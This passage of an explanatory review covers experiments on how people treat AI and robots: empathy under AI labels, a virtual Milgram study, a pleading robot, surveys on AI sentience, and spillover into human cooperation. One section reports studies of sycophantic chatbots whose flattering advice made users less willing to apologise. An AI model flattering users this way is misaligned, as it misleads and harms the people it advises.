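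The evidence from ratings of a single reply is less consistent. In Rubin and colleagues' first study, the AI label lowered ratings of understanding, shared feeling and concern. Zhao found a clear gap for shared feeling and concern but not for understanding. However, the gap for understanding was close to significant, and finding that one gap is significant and another is not does not establish that the gaps differ in size.

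A related explanation is that most people think a machine that writes "I'm so sorry" cannot mean it, whereas a person might. If this is what bothers people, they should value a human message less when they suspect that AI helped to write it, and Rubin and colleagues found that they did. But a cold or formulaic reply could have made people suspicious in the first place, and Zhao did not find a clear effect of suspicion in her smaller sample. The low ratings for physicians working with AI also fit this explanation, but people rated that advice as less reliable too, so they may just have distrusted the AI's medical advice.

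People may also want to feel that they are worth someone's time. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait just so that a human would read about their experience, even though they would get no reply. The wording of a message cannot explain that choice. The idea that human empathy helps build a relationship in which the other person will help again cannot explain it either, because the readers were strangers, though people may carry habits from their friendships into such encounters.

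A general dislike of AI is an alternative to all these explanations. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect the aversion people show towards advice from algorithms. The smaller label effect among people who like AI is consistent with this. However, a general dislike does not easily explain why the label matters for shared feeling but hardly at all for understanding.

### When people would rather hear from a machine

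In some experiments the AI label made people feel better. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 600 people imagine arriving late for work at a bookshop and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. The participants wrote about what had happened, then all heard the same supportive message. Half thought it came from a coworker and half thought it came from an AI.

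People who thought they had heard from an AI were less afraid of being judged (*d* = 0.44), less anxious (*d* = 0.57) and less stressed. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, the AI label had similar benefits whether it was compared with a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline, so familiarity was not the reason. These experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. A third, in 2023, used live conversations about people's own bad encounters and also found less fear of judgement and better well-being with AI. The AI and the humans wrote different messages there, so the label may not explain the whole effect.

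This seems to contradict Rubin and colleagues, who found fewer negative emotions under the *human* label. The different situations may explain this. Someone whose boss has just told them off for being late has a reason to fear another person's opinion, as did the patients who were more willing to talk about their health to an interviewer they thought was automated, whereas someone who is grieving may have less to be ashamed of and more need of company. No experiment has yet tested this by varying how embarrassing the problem is while keeping the message the same under both labels.

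Raveendhran and Foulk also suggest that AI benefits from low expectations. In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.4 out of 7 and AI's at 2.7. In later experiments with real conversations, AI exceeded people's expectations more than human helpers did, and this was associated with higher ratings of its support. If a high score partly means "empathic for a machine", people can give AI a high score and still prefer a person. Low expectations cannot fully explain the ratings, because AI also did well with raters who saw no labels.

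### What single messages leave out

In most of these studies, participants give a rating within minutes of a single reply. The APS Observer's *Teaching* points out that many of the 23 studies Ong and colleagues reviewed were short-term. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* raises a similar concern about a medical review in which the pooled results of 13 studies favoured AI on perceived empathy. Those studies relied mainly on written replies and often on raters who were not the patients, so they provide little evidence about care over time.

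Immediate ratings also favour agreement. A friend who says that a quarrel was partly your fault may get a low rating that evening but prove more useful a month later. Friends also remember earlier troubles and ask for help in return. A stranger's paragraph has none of these advantages, so comparing it with an AI's does not show whether AI comforts people better than their friends do. The comparison may also be unfair to AI, since people who have talked to the same chatbot for months may react to the label differently from newcomers.

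Results for longer interactions are mixed. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation and benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. Raveendhran and Foulk cite 2025 research in which companion apps eased loneliness as much as talking to another person did. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that using companions on Character.AI was associated with lower well-being. That result came from a survey, and may reflect unhappy people being more likely to seek out a companion.

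It would be much harder to isolate the label's effect over months than for one message. False labels would leave some people confiding in a machine for months while believing it was a person, but if the labels were true, the human and AI conversations would become increasingly different.

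## Helping and harming machines, and what people think they owe them

People who accept comfort from a machine can also treat it in ways that would hurt a person. In the games for money, the machine did not complain when people kept the points, and Americans felt little guilt. Other experiments have used virtual figures, robots and chatbots that protest, plead or appear to suffer. Many people hesitate to harm these, some even when they know nothing is being hurt.

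### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. Unknown to the volunteers, the stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts despite the actor's screams. The deception and distress caused so much controversy that researchers can no longer repeat the experiment in its original form.

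In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the actor with a computer-generated woman in a virtual-reality room. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. They tested her memory for pairs of words and pressed a button to "shock" her each time she failed. The program made her fail 20 times.

Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman throughout. She objected that she had never agreed to this, demanded to stop, and near the end slumped forward and fell silent. The other 11 saw her during a brief introduction, and then a partition hid her. From then on her answers appeared as text, and she never protested.

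| | Woman visible (23 people) | Woman hidden (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the last shock | 6 | 0 |
| Stopped, or said later that they had wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Median wait when she gave no answer to question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Read question 28 out again | 8 | 0 |

The waiting times are the most informative result. The instructions said that silence counted as a wrong answer, so participants gained nothing by waiting. Yet those who could see the woman staring at them waited about three times as long as those who could not, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The evidence on early stopping is weaker, because with groups this small, chance would produce a gap like six people stopping in one group and none in the other about 15% of the time.

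Participants who could see her also became more stressed. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats per minute before the test to 78 near the end, while the other group's rose from 78 to 79.

Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that nobody was in pain, but that everything they saw and heard gave them an implicit sense that they were hurting someone. One woman said she had to keep reminding herself that it was only virtual reality. In a pilot test, one man thought he saw discomfort in the figure even though the researchers had programmed it to show none.

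The experiment shows only that knowing the woman was unreal did not remove people's reluctance to shock her. It does not measure how much that belief mattered, because nobody in it thought she was real. The two conditions also differed in both whether people could see the woman and whether she protested. Despite their discomfort, 17 of the 23 people who could see her gave every shock.

### Switching off a robot that objects

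People switch most machines off at the end of the day, which nobody would do to a person. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) used this difference in an experiment, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. In it, 85 people in Germany, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Half met a chatty version that joked and talked about itself, and half met a businesslike one.

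The experimenter then told the participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. The participants thought they were testing new software, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's lines from a script.

Thirteen of 43 people left the robot on when it pleaded, compared with one of 42 when it stayed silent. Of these 14 people, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Some gave reasons that had little to do with its welfare, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of pressing the wrong thing. People did not leave the chatty robot on significantly more often than the businesslike one, so a single plea seems to have influenced them more than ten minutes of friendliness.

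People who did switch the robot off took an average of 10 seconds when it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds when it had not. The average was highest, at about 14 seconds, when the businesslike robot pleaded, compared with 6 seconds when the chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst contradicted people's impression of a robot that had shown no feelings before. If so, some of the delay reflects surprise more than compassion. A few very slow people may also have raised the 14-second average, since the times in that group varied greatly.

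Participants could spare the robot by doing nothing, and they gave up nothing by sparing it. They knew it was a machine, but the experimenters, unlike Slater's, had told them nothing about whether it could suffer. One man who left it on wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good person does not want to put "anything or anyone" through it.

People easily overcome this reluctance when told to harm a machine. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Milgram's studies with a robot as the victim. Every participant went up to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version with a human actor, although many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot. In another experiment, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to, and most giggled as they did it. The Milgram comparison suggests that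 people harm machines more readily than they harm each other, but the two samples were tested decades apart.

### Sacrificing a robot or hurting a chatbot for gain

Sari Nijssen and colleagues studied how people weigh a robot's survival against human lives by asking participants to imagine deciding whether to sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot or an obviously mechanical one. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Radboud University in the Netherlands, reports that the more human the robot seemed, the harder people found the decision. They were also less willing to sacrifice the robot when they had read that it was conscious, with its own thoughts, pain and emotions.

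*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites a similar result by Lee and colleagues, in which people gave robots more moral consideration if they were described as able to feel. Players in the dictator game also gave more money to robots described that way. But someone can spare a robot in a story where it feels pain and still think that no real robot does. These studies show that people think they would owe something to a machine that feels, but not that they think they have encountered one.

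*Moral Concern for AI* reports an experiment called the "AI Harm Game", in which 498 Americans interacted with GPT-4o over three rounds. In each round they could harm the AI for a small bonus in real money. If they did, it vividly simulated suffering, and if they refrained, it thanked them. Participants generally doubted that AIs can suffer, but they harmed GPT-4o in only 1.4 of the three rounds on average and became less willing to do so as the game went on. Women and older people were more reluctant to harm it, while people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were less reluctant.

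The average would be the same whether slightly under half of the participants harmed the AI every time and the rest never did, or everyone harmed it about half the time. But the decline over the rounds suggests that some people changed their minds after seeing the first response. They may have begun to care about the AI, or decided that a few cents were not worth another unpleasant message.

Doubting that a machine can suffer and paying to spare it can both be reasonable. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI can suffer, and would give up *v* dollars to avoid inflicting such suffering on a being that certainly could. For a bonus of *b* dollars, the player should spare the AI if

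*p* × *v* > *b*.

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a machine suffers, and who would pay $10 to spare a creature that certainly does, should give up any bonus below 50 cents to spare the machine but take a bonus of $5. Their belief about the machine is the same in both cases, so a small-stakes experiment alone cannot show how likely people think it is that a machine suffers.

### What people say when asked

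The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of opinion on such questions since 2021. A sentient being can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the latest wave, from late 2024, which covered 1,099 adults chosen to represent the American population.

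| | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist now? | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Are they possible? | 35% | 25% | 40% |

More than half of these people therefore would not rule out that some existing machine can feel. Most had little experience to go on, since only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. That share has surely risen since.

Two thirds of respondents (66%) supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. This is poor evidence of concern for machines, because respondents could want a ban to protect either people or the AI itself, and the survey also finds that many Americans see advanced AI as a serious risk.

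Other survey questions address treatment more directly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier wave, from 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, while 38% supported legal rights for them. The gap would make sense if people are more generous when generosity requires little of them. Showing respect takes good manners, but legal rights could stop an owner from deleting a machine or making it work.

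Both of those questions assume that the AI is sentient, but most people do not believe the machines they use are. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including animals and inanimate objects. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they gave AIs higher ratings for whether an AI can be treated rightly or wrongly than for whether it can feel. Some people evidently think it can be wrong to mistreat a thing that feels nothing, perhaps because it belongs to someone or because of what cruelty shows about the person who commits it.

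The choice of sample also affects the answers. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute asked the same questions of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website many researchers use to recruit participants. These people expressed less moral concern for AI than the national sample, and only 11% thought that sentient AI exists. They had also used AI more, but that does not explain their lower concern, since people with more exposure to AI tended to express more concern. Experiments that recruit from Prolific may underestimate how much the wider public cares.

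### Why reluctance, stated belief and paid choices disagree

The same person could say in a survey that chatbots feel nothing, pause for ten seconds when a robot pleads with them, and keep a machine's money without hesitating. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because each situation brings out something different in the person.

Survey questions ask for considered opinions, usually about a whole category of machines. A scream or a plea is instead a social cue, and people's reactions to it fit Nass and Moon's account of mindless habits. Slater's participants reacted to the virtual woman's distress while knowing that it was fake, much as people flinch at a film. Unlike film viewers, they could stop what happened next, which may be why several of them waited or withdrew.

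In the trust game, a second mover who keeps all 100 points sees nothing happen to the AI. People may not see taking points from a machine as harm in the way they see making it scream. This would explain why three in ten people left a pleading robot on, although most Americans in the trust game exploited an AI that had trusted them.

What people stand to gain or lose also matters. They lost nothing by leaving the robot on, earned a small bonus for hurting GPT-4o, and gave up 30 of 100 points by sharing in the trust game. But all these experiments involved little real money, so these incentives alone seem unlikely to explain the difference. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the AI in a trust game express disappointment when a player keeps everything, and by varying how much the player stands to gain.

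People may also spare a machine for their own sake, because they dislike the sound of screaming or want to think of themselves as kind. Participants in Horstmann's experiment knew that cameras were recording them, and those in the AI Harm Game received thanks for holding back. Someone with such reasons could treat a machine well while being certain that it feels nothing.

How people treat a machine is not evidence of what they owe it. Horstmann's study used the same robot and the same operator, who sat next door, in every session. When the operator pressed a key to play a line of recorded speech, people became 13 times as likely to spare the robot, but the recording cannot have changed whether the robot could feel. Their greater reluctance to harm it therefore did not reflect a change in the robot's interests.

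A lack of guilt is equally poor evidence that machines feel nothing. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. The doctors' clear consciences had no bearing on whether the babies were suffering. A majority in a survey can't settle the question either, because respondents have no better way than anyone else to tell whether a machine feels anything.

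### The case for and against duties to machines

If a machine feels nothing and has no interests, exploiting it does not wrong the machine. Doing so may still wrong a person who was due to receive the machine's earnings, and some philosophers argue that it could make people crueller to one another. If some machines can feel, or will one day, a habit of exploiting them without guilt is dangerous. Guilt helps stop people from taking advantage of each other, and a developer can run the same AI model in millions of conversations at once.

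Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, gave one of the best-known arguments against moral standing for machines in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that are not persons. People design and own robots and choose their goals, so they also decide whether to build robots they would owe anything, and Bryson thinks they should not. She argues that treating robots as persons would divert time and resources from people, and would let manufacturers and owners shift responsibility for what their machines do.

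Her argument works best for a machine like Horstmann's robot, whose fear consisted of a line that somebody wrote. It works less well if feeling could arise without anyone intending it. Developers of LLMs train a very large network on text and then find out what it does, so they might not know if they had built something that suffers. Owning a machine also does not settle whether people have duties to it, since people own dogs and breed them for particular purposes but still have duties to them. Bryson's advice not to build such machines may be sound, but it gives no guidance on how to treat one that already exists.

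The philosopher John Danaher argues almost the reverse in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). On his view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, if a robot consistently behaves much like a being that everyone agrees has moral standing, people should grant the robot the same standing. Danaher treats behaviour as evidence of feelings, rather than as all there is to them. Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, so people have to judge from what it does, and he thinks it would be inconsistent to accept that evidence from an animal but not from a machine.

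Danaher's test depends on how the machine behaves, not on how people react to it. One frightened sentence from a robot would not come close to passing. An LLM might come much closer, and this is the most serious difficulty for the theory, because developers train LLMs on enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of fear and pain. A model trained to continue such text will produce convincing descriptions of fear whether or not it feels any. Imitation of human complaints is the obvious explanation for a chatbot's words but an unlikely one for a dog's yelp, so the chatbot's words are much weaker evidence of feeling.

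Once people know that a system's training would produce talk of suffering whether or not it suffers, they have good reason to give such talk less weight. A behaviourist can reply that behaviour has to come first, because people only learned which bodies and brains go with feeling by watching how creatures behave. That may be how the knowledge began, but people can now also take a system's training into account.

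Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo, also philosophers, look at the designer's responsibilities instead. Under their "emotional alignment design policy", an AI system should draw emotional reactions from users that suit its actual capacities and moral standing. A toy that feels nothing but begs for its life would draw too much sympathy, and a machine that has feelings but looks and sounds like a ticket dispenser would draw too little. The policy would rule out the plea made by Horstmann's robot. It also responds to the main lesson of these experiments, that a designer can raise or lower people's compassion with a few words.

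*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy assumes someone can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Nobody can do this for LLMs at present. Matching an emotional reaction to that uncertainty would be difficult, because feelings are hard to adjust so finely and it is not clear what a 10% chance of suffering ought to feel like. Schwitzgebel's companion proposal, that developers should not create systems whose moral standing is radically unclear, would avoid the problem. The review notes that this is an ideal, and that developers may not be able to go straight from clearly unconscious machines to clearly sentient ones.

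### Letting a chatbot end the conversation

Anthropic acted on this uncertainty in August 2025, when it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat service if a user is persistently harmful or abusive. The company says in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that it is highly uncertain whether Claude or any other LLM has moral status, now or in the future. It describes the feature as a low-cost way to reduce the risk to the models' welfare, in case such welfare is possible, and adds that the feature is relevant to alignment and safeguards.

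Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's preferences before releasing it. The model strongly preferred not to carry out harmful tasks, such as providing sexual content involving minors or information that would enable terrorism. It showed what the company calls "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and in simulated conversations it tended to leave when it could.

These findings have the same weakness as other evidence from an LLM's behaviour. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, so a model would probably show an aversion to them even if it felt nothing. But Anthropic can justify a precaution without showing that Claude suffers. As with the player who gives up a small bonus, a low probability of suffering can be reason enough if the precaution requires little sacrifice.

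Anthropic has kept the disruption to users small. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can then start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The greatest potential harm would be cutting off someone in a crisis, and Anthropic directs Claude not to end chats when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

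A precaution can still do harm that doesn't show up in the product. Bryson's argument suggests that a chatbot which ends conversations with abusive users invites people to see it as a person with feelings to protect. If Claude feels nothing, the feature would draw more sympathy than Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy allows. Anthropic limits this risk by making the feature rare, and expects the vast majority of users never to notice it. The argument that a precaution has little downside would be much harder to apply to measures that people did notice, such as refusing to delete old models or paying an AI for its work.

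## Whether dealings with machines change how people treat each other

Someone who is certain that a chatbot feels nothing may still have a reason not to abuse it, if abusing it would make them harsher with people. Immanuel Kant made this argument about animals. He held that nobody can wrong an animal, because animals are not rational agents, but he told his students that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". On this view, kindness to a dog is an indirect duty to other people. *Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026) applies the argument to AI, using the example of BadClaude, a joke program that lets users crack an animated whip at Anthropic's Claude to hurry it along.

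Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics at MIT, has made a similar case for protecting social robots, which interact with people in lifelike ways. If people react to these robots partly as they would to animals, learning to ignore a robot's cries might make it easier to ignore a living creature's.

Regev notes that the FBI began tracking animal cruelty in 2016 because it often precedes violence against people. But a violent temperament could cause both, in which case stopping someone from hurting animals would not protect people. Research on violent video games also gives Regev's argument limited support. In 2020 the American Psychological Association found too little evidence that these games cause violent behaviour, though it did find a small link with milder aggression such as shouting and pushing. Regev replies that players have no relationship with the characters they shoot, whereas many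 people confide in a chatbot every day.

Researchers can test for carry-over, an effect of dealing with a machine on how a person later treats other people. Merely believing that a partner is a machine might make people colder towards the next person they meet, or people might copy a selfish machine. Kant made the narrower claim that people harden themselves by their own cruelty. Testing it requires comparing people who treated a machine badly with similar people who treated it well.

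### Ten rounds with a bot, then ten with a person

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments in which 4,171 American adults made 83,411 decisions. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner introduced as either a robot or another participant. A program chose the partner's moves under both labels. Participants then played ten more rounds with someone new, whom the researchers truthfully described as human.

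The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The researchers varied the label and the strategy independently.

They report their results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so a person who cooperates 60% of the time has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. In Study 1 the odds ratio for the bot label was 0.35. Someone who would cooperate with a human 60% of the time would have odds of 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525 with a bot, or a cooperation rate of 34%.

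| Effect on the odds of cooperating | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot label, during the first game | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Bot label in the first game, on play with the next human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| First partner played tit for tat, on play with the next human | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| First partner always cooperated, on play with the next human | 1.86 | 1.60 |

The last two rows compare these partners with one that chose at random.

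In Study 1, people who had played with a supposed bot later cooperated less with a real person, and the gap widened during the second game. The odds ratio was 0.48, which means that someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would cooperate 42% of the time. These percentages are for one individual. The gap between group averages is smaller, because some people almost always or almost never cooperate, and labelling a partner as a bot hardly changes what they do.

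Study 1 probably overstates the carry-over. The researchers paired people who had played the same first game, so two players who had both just faced a bot could make each other behave worse. Those players were also slightly more suspicious that their new partner was not a real person. Some may have treated a human badly because they thought they were playing another machine, which would be the ordinary machine penalty rather than carry-over.

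Study 2 paired people without regard to their first game. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the odds ratio moved to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.89). A person with a 60% chance of cooperating would now drop to 53%. The effect is modest, but it persisted in a large experiment designed to remove the obvious alternative explanations.

### How the first partner played

The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person, about as strongly when that partner was a bot as when it was a supposed human. People cooperated more with the next person if their first partner had played tit-for-tat or had always cooperated. In Study 2 these benefits faded within about five rounds. People whose first partner had always defected began the second game normally but then cooperated less and less, perhaps because they were quicker to give up on a new partner.

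Playing tit-for-tat could therefore more than offset the effect of being labelled a bot, at least at first. Multiplying the Study 2 estimates gives 0.74 × 1.93 = 1.43, so people who had met a tit-for-tat bot started the second game more cooperative than people who had met a supposed human playing at random. People who had met a supposed human playing tit-for-tat would have started even more cooperative.

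Harrell and Traeger suspected that people feel less empathy for a bot and that some of this carries over to the next person they deal with. In Study 2 they measured participants' empathy for the first partner after revealing its label but before play began. People expecting a bot scored 0.91 points lower, and each additional point of empathy was associated with 12% higher odds of cooperating with the next person. These figures imply an odds ratio of about 0.90 through empathy. The total carry-over was an odds ratio of about 0.74, or 0.90 × 0.82, with the 0.82 covering everything else. Empathy would therefore account for roughly a third of the carry-over.

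Even that third is uncertain, because the researchers did not vary empathy independently of the label. People who say they feel compassion for an unseen partner may be more cooperative anyway. The test also used empathy for the first partner, so it does not show that people felt less for the second.

### Whether bots make people worse or humans make them better

Every first partner in these experiments was labelled either a bot or a human, so the results could mean that ten rounds with a bot make people less cooperative, or that ten rounds with a supposed human make them more cooperative. A third group that spent the same few minutes on a solitary puzzle would help distinguish between these explanations.

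Missing out on the good effects of dealing with a person is different from becoming hard. The distinction matters a great deal for Kant's argument, which is about hardening, but hardly at all for a company replacing its staff with chatbots, since its customers lose contact with a person either way.

Harrell and Traeger's analysis poses a further difficulty because it adjusts the second-game results for how often each participant cooperated in the first game. If people become selfish by practising on a bot, as Kant described, that practice consists of defecting in the first game, so the adjusted odds ratios mostly leave out its effect. They compare people who played a bot with people who cooperated equally often with a supposed human. Anyone who cooperated that often with a bot is probably more cooperative by nature, which would tend to hide part of the carry-over.

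The bots were also very simple. They appeared as a picture of a robot and never spoke. People moved from one partner to the next within minutes, playing the same game on the same screen. The machine penalty seems to shrink or disappear when people can talk to an LLM first, so the carry-over might shrink too.

### Unfair machines and harsher judgements

In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), an AI or a human gave participants an unfair share of money or tasks. Participants then played an unrelated game in which they could give up some of their own reward to punish a person who had acted selfishly.

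| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with tasks in the first game and real stakes in the second | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The rates may have been much higher after Experiment 1 because the researchers added a fair player to the second game. The gap between AI and human appeared in every version. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to people blaming the AI less for the unfair share, which left them with less desire to punish the next wrongdoer.

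The title implies that unfair AI makes people indifferent, but this study also lacked a neutral comparison. Being cheated by a person makes people angry, and they may take it out on the next selfish person they meet. If so, the participants who had met an AI were in their usual mood. Harrell and Traeger's data suggest a similar leniency towards machines. By the seventh round of their Study 1, people were cooperating more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same, although some may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating.

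People are also somewhat more forgiving of selfishness towards machines than towards humans. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, 22% of participants gave to a person who had refused to help a bot, and 16% gave to a person who had refused to help a human. Most participants withheld help in both cases, so refusing to help a bot still counted against a person.

In an experiment reported in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants worked on a creative task with GPT-4, which the researchers introduced to some as an AI and to others as a person called Alex. Those who thought they had worked with an AI later rated an unrelated person's work more harshly, even when they believed that person would never see the rating. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and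 colleagues, 2026) puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the AI group would be a harsher judge than a random person from the Alex group about 57% of the time.

People who believed they were working with an AI also wrote more demanding messages, which fits the idea that a curt manner carries over to how people treat each other. But the researchers varied the label, not people's manner, so the label could have changed people's mood, which then led to both the curtness and the harsh ratings.

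### Cars that steer themselves

Machines can affect how people treat each other without being anybody's partner. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet. The two cars approached each other on a single road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the far end. Swerving off the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Over ten rounds, a pair driving manually could do well by taking turns to give way.

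Drivers took turns in 5% of rounds without communication and in 25% when they could send "Go ahead" and "Thank you". With automatic braking, drivers still decided whether to give way, and they took turns in 32% of rounds when they could send messages. When the cars could steer themselves out of a head-on crash, nobody took turns, with or without messages.

Automatic steering removed the drivers' reason to give way. In Chicken, a player yields for fear of a crash, and without that fear, driving straight paid best whatever the other driver did. When both groups could send messages, drivers with automatic steering also earned more, about 65 cents a round compared with 56 cents for manual drivers.

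The evidence of carry-over comes from pairs who lost the automatic steering after five rounds. Giving way should have become worthwhile again, but these drivers showed no clear sign of doing it more. There were only 15 such pairs, too few to rule out a partial recovery. They also kept the same partner, and after five rounds of racing at each other, they may have expected the other driver to continue. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) again found that automatic steering made drivers more self-interested, this time with both physical and virtual cars, in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*. Drivers in both experiments always knew that the other driver was human, so the results concern what happens when a machine takes over a decision.

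### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed people for longer and compared chatbot use with a neutral activity. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished.

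The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering things like belonging to a community), or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported more desire for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end. Chatting may make people more interested in being with others, or it may leave them unsatisfied.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern. People who think highly of a chatbot may just be more willing to credit it with improving their lives.

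This trial is weak evidence that chatbots have no effect on how people treat each other. With about 78 people in each group, it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on harsh ratings. It relied on self-reports, and the researchers did not observe participants dealing with other people or ask them to be unkind to Replika. Gu and colleagues cite another study, which lasted four weeks, in which heavier chatbot users reported socialising less. That study had no group without AI, so it cannot establish that the chatbot was the cause.

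### What would support Kant's argument

These experiments make it harder to claim that people keep their dealings with machines entirely separate from their dealings with each other. But none of the researchers randomly assigned people to treat a machine well or badly and then measured how they treated a person. Researchers could adapt the AI Harm Game to do this by offering some players a bonus large enough that most would hurt the AI for it, and others a bonus so small that most would refuse. Both groups, and a third that had never encountered the AI, would then divide money with a stranger. If the group offered the large bonus gave the stranger less than the others did, and differences in earnings did not explain it, hurting the AI would be a plausible cause.

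Even a clear result would support only a limited indirect duty to treat machines well. Such a duty is only as strong as the effect behind it, so one angry message to a chatbot would matter very little, though Gu and colleagues argue that small effects could add up over vast numbers of conversations. The duty would also not apply to anyone who could abuse a machine and remain kind to people. A similar objection is often made to Kant's view of animals, which seems to miss what is wrong with hurting a dog. The objection is weaker for a machine that feels nothing, because abusing it may involve no wrong beyond the effect on people.

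Some of the carry-over may come from flattery rather than cruelty. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received flattering advice from a chatbot about a conflict became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Being polite to the chatbot would not obviously have prevented this. Gu and colleagues recommend that designers build systems that disagree when they should, object calmly to abuse and make it clear when a human takes over the conversation.

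Making machines more lifelike so that people will be kinder to them could lead people to treat each other worse. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment by Kim and McGill in which people watched a robot either dance or move objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to accept inhumane treatment of human service workers. Gu and colleagues attribute such results to people seeing less difference between humans and machines, and so seeing humans as less human.

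## What the pooled studies show

Individual experiments on the effect of believing a partner is a machine often give conflicting results, as the American and Japanese trust games did. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For their meta-analysis, Zhou and colleagues searched four databases in February 2024, screened 11,456 records and kept 162 studies that compared a human partner with a matched machine. They could average the results of only 146, because the other 16 measured reactions that too few researchers had studied. They released the review as a preprint in September 2025 and do not seem to have published it in a journal since.

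A study qualified if participants dealt one-to-one with a partner they believed to be human or machine, and if both kinds of partner played the same role equally well. The partners' looks and voices could differ, so not every comparison isolates the effect of the belief.

Zhou and colleagues sorted 468 results into 23 kinds of response and averaged each kind separately. A 2015 meta-analysis had grouped feelings, task performance and bodily reactions together as "social influence". It found that virtual figures had more influence when a human controlled them, but a single average could not show whether people were kinder to those figures or worked harder.

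### Reading an effect size

One experiment measures dollars and another measures guilt on a seven-point scale. To average them, Zhou and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (machine average − human average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how much individuals differ. *J* is a number just below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate gaps. With 20 people in each group, it is about 0.98. Cohen's *d* is calculated the same way but without *J*.

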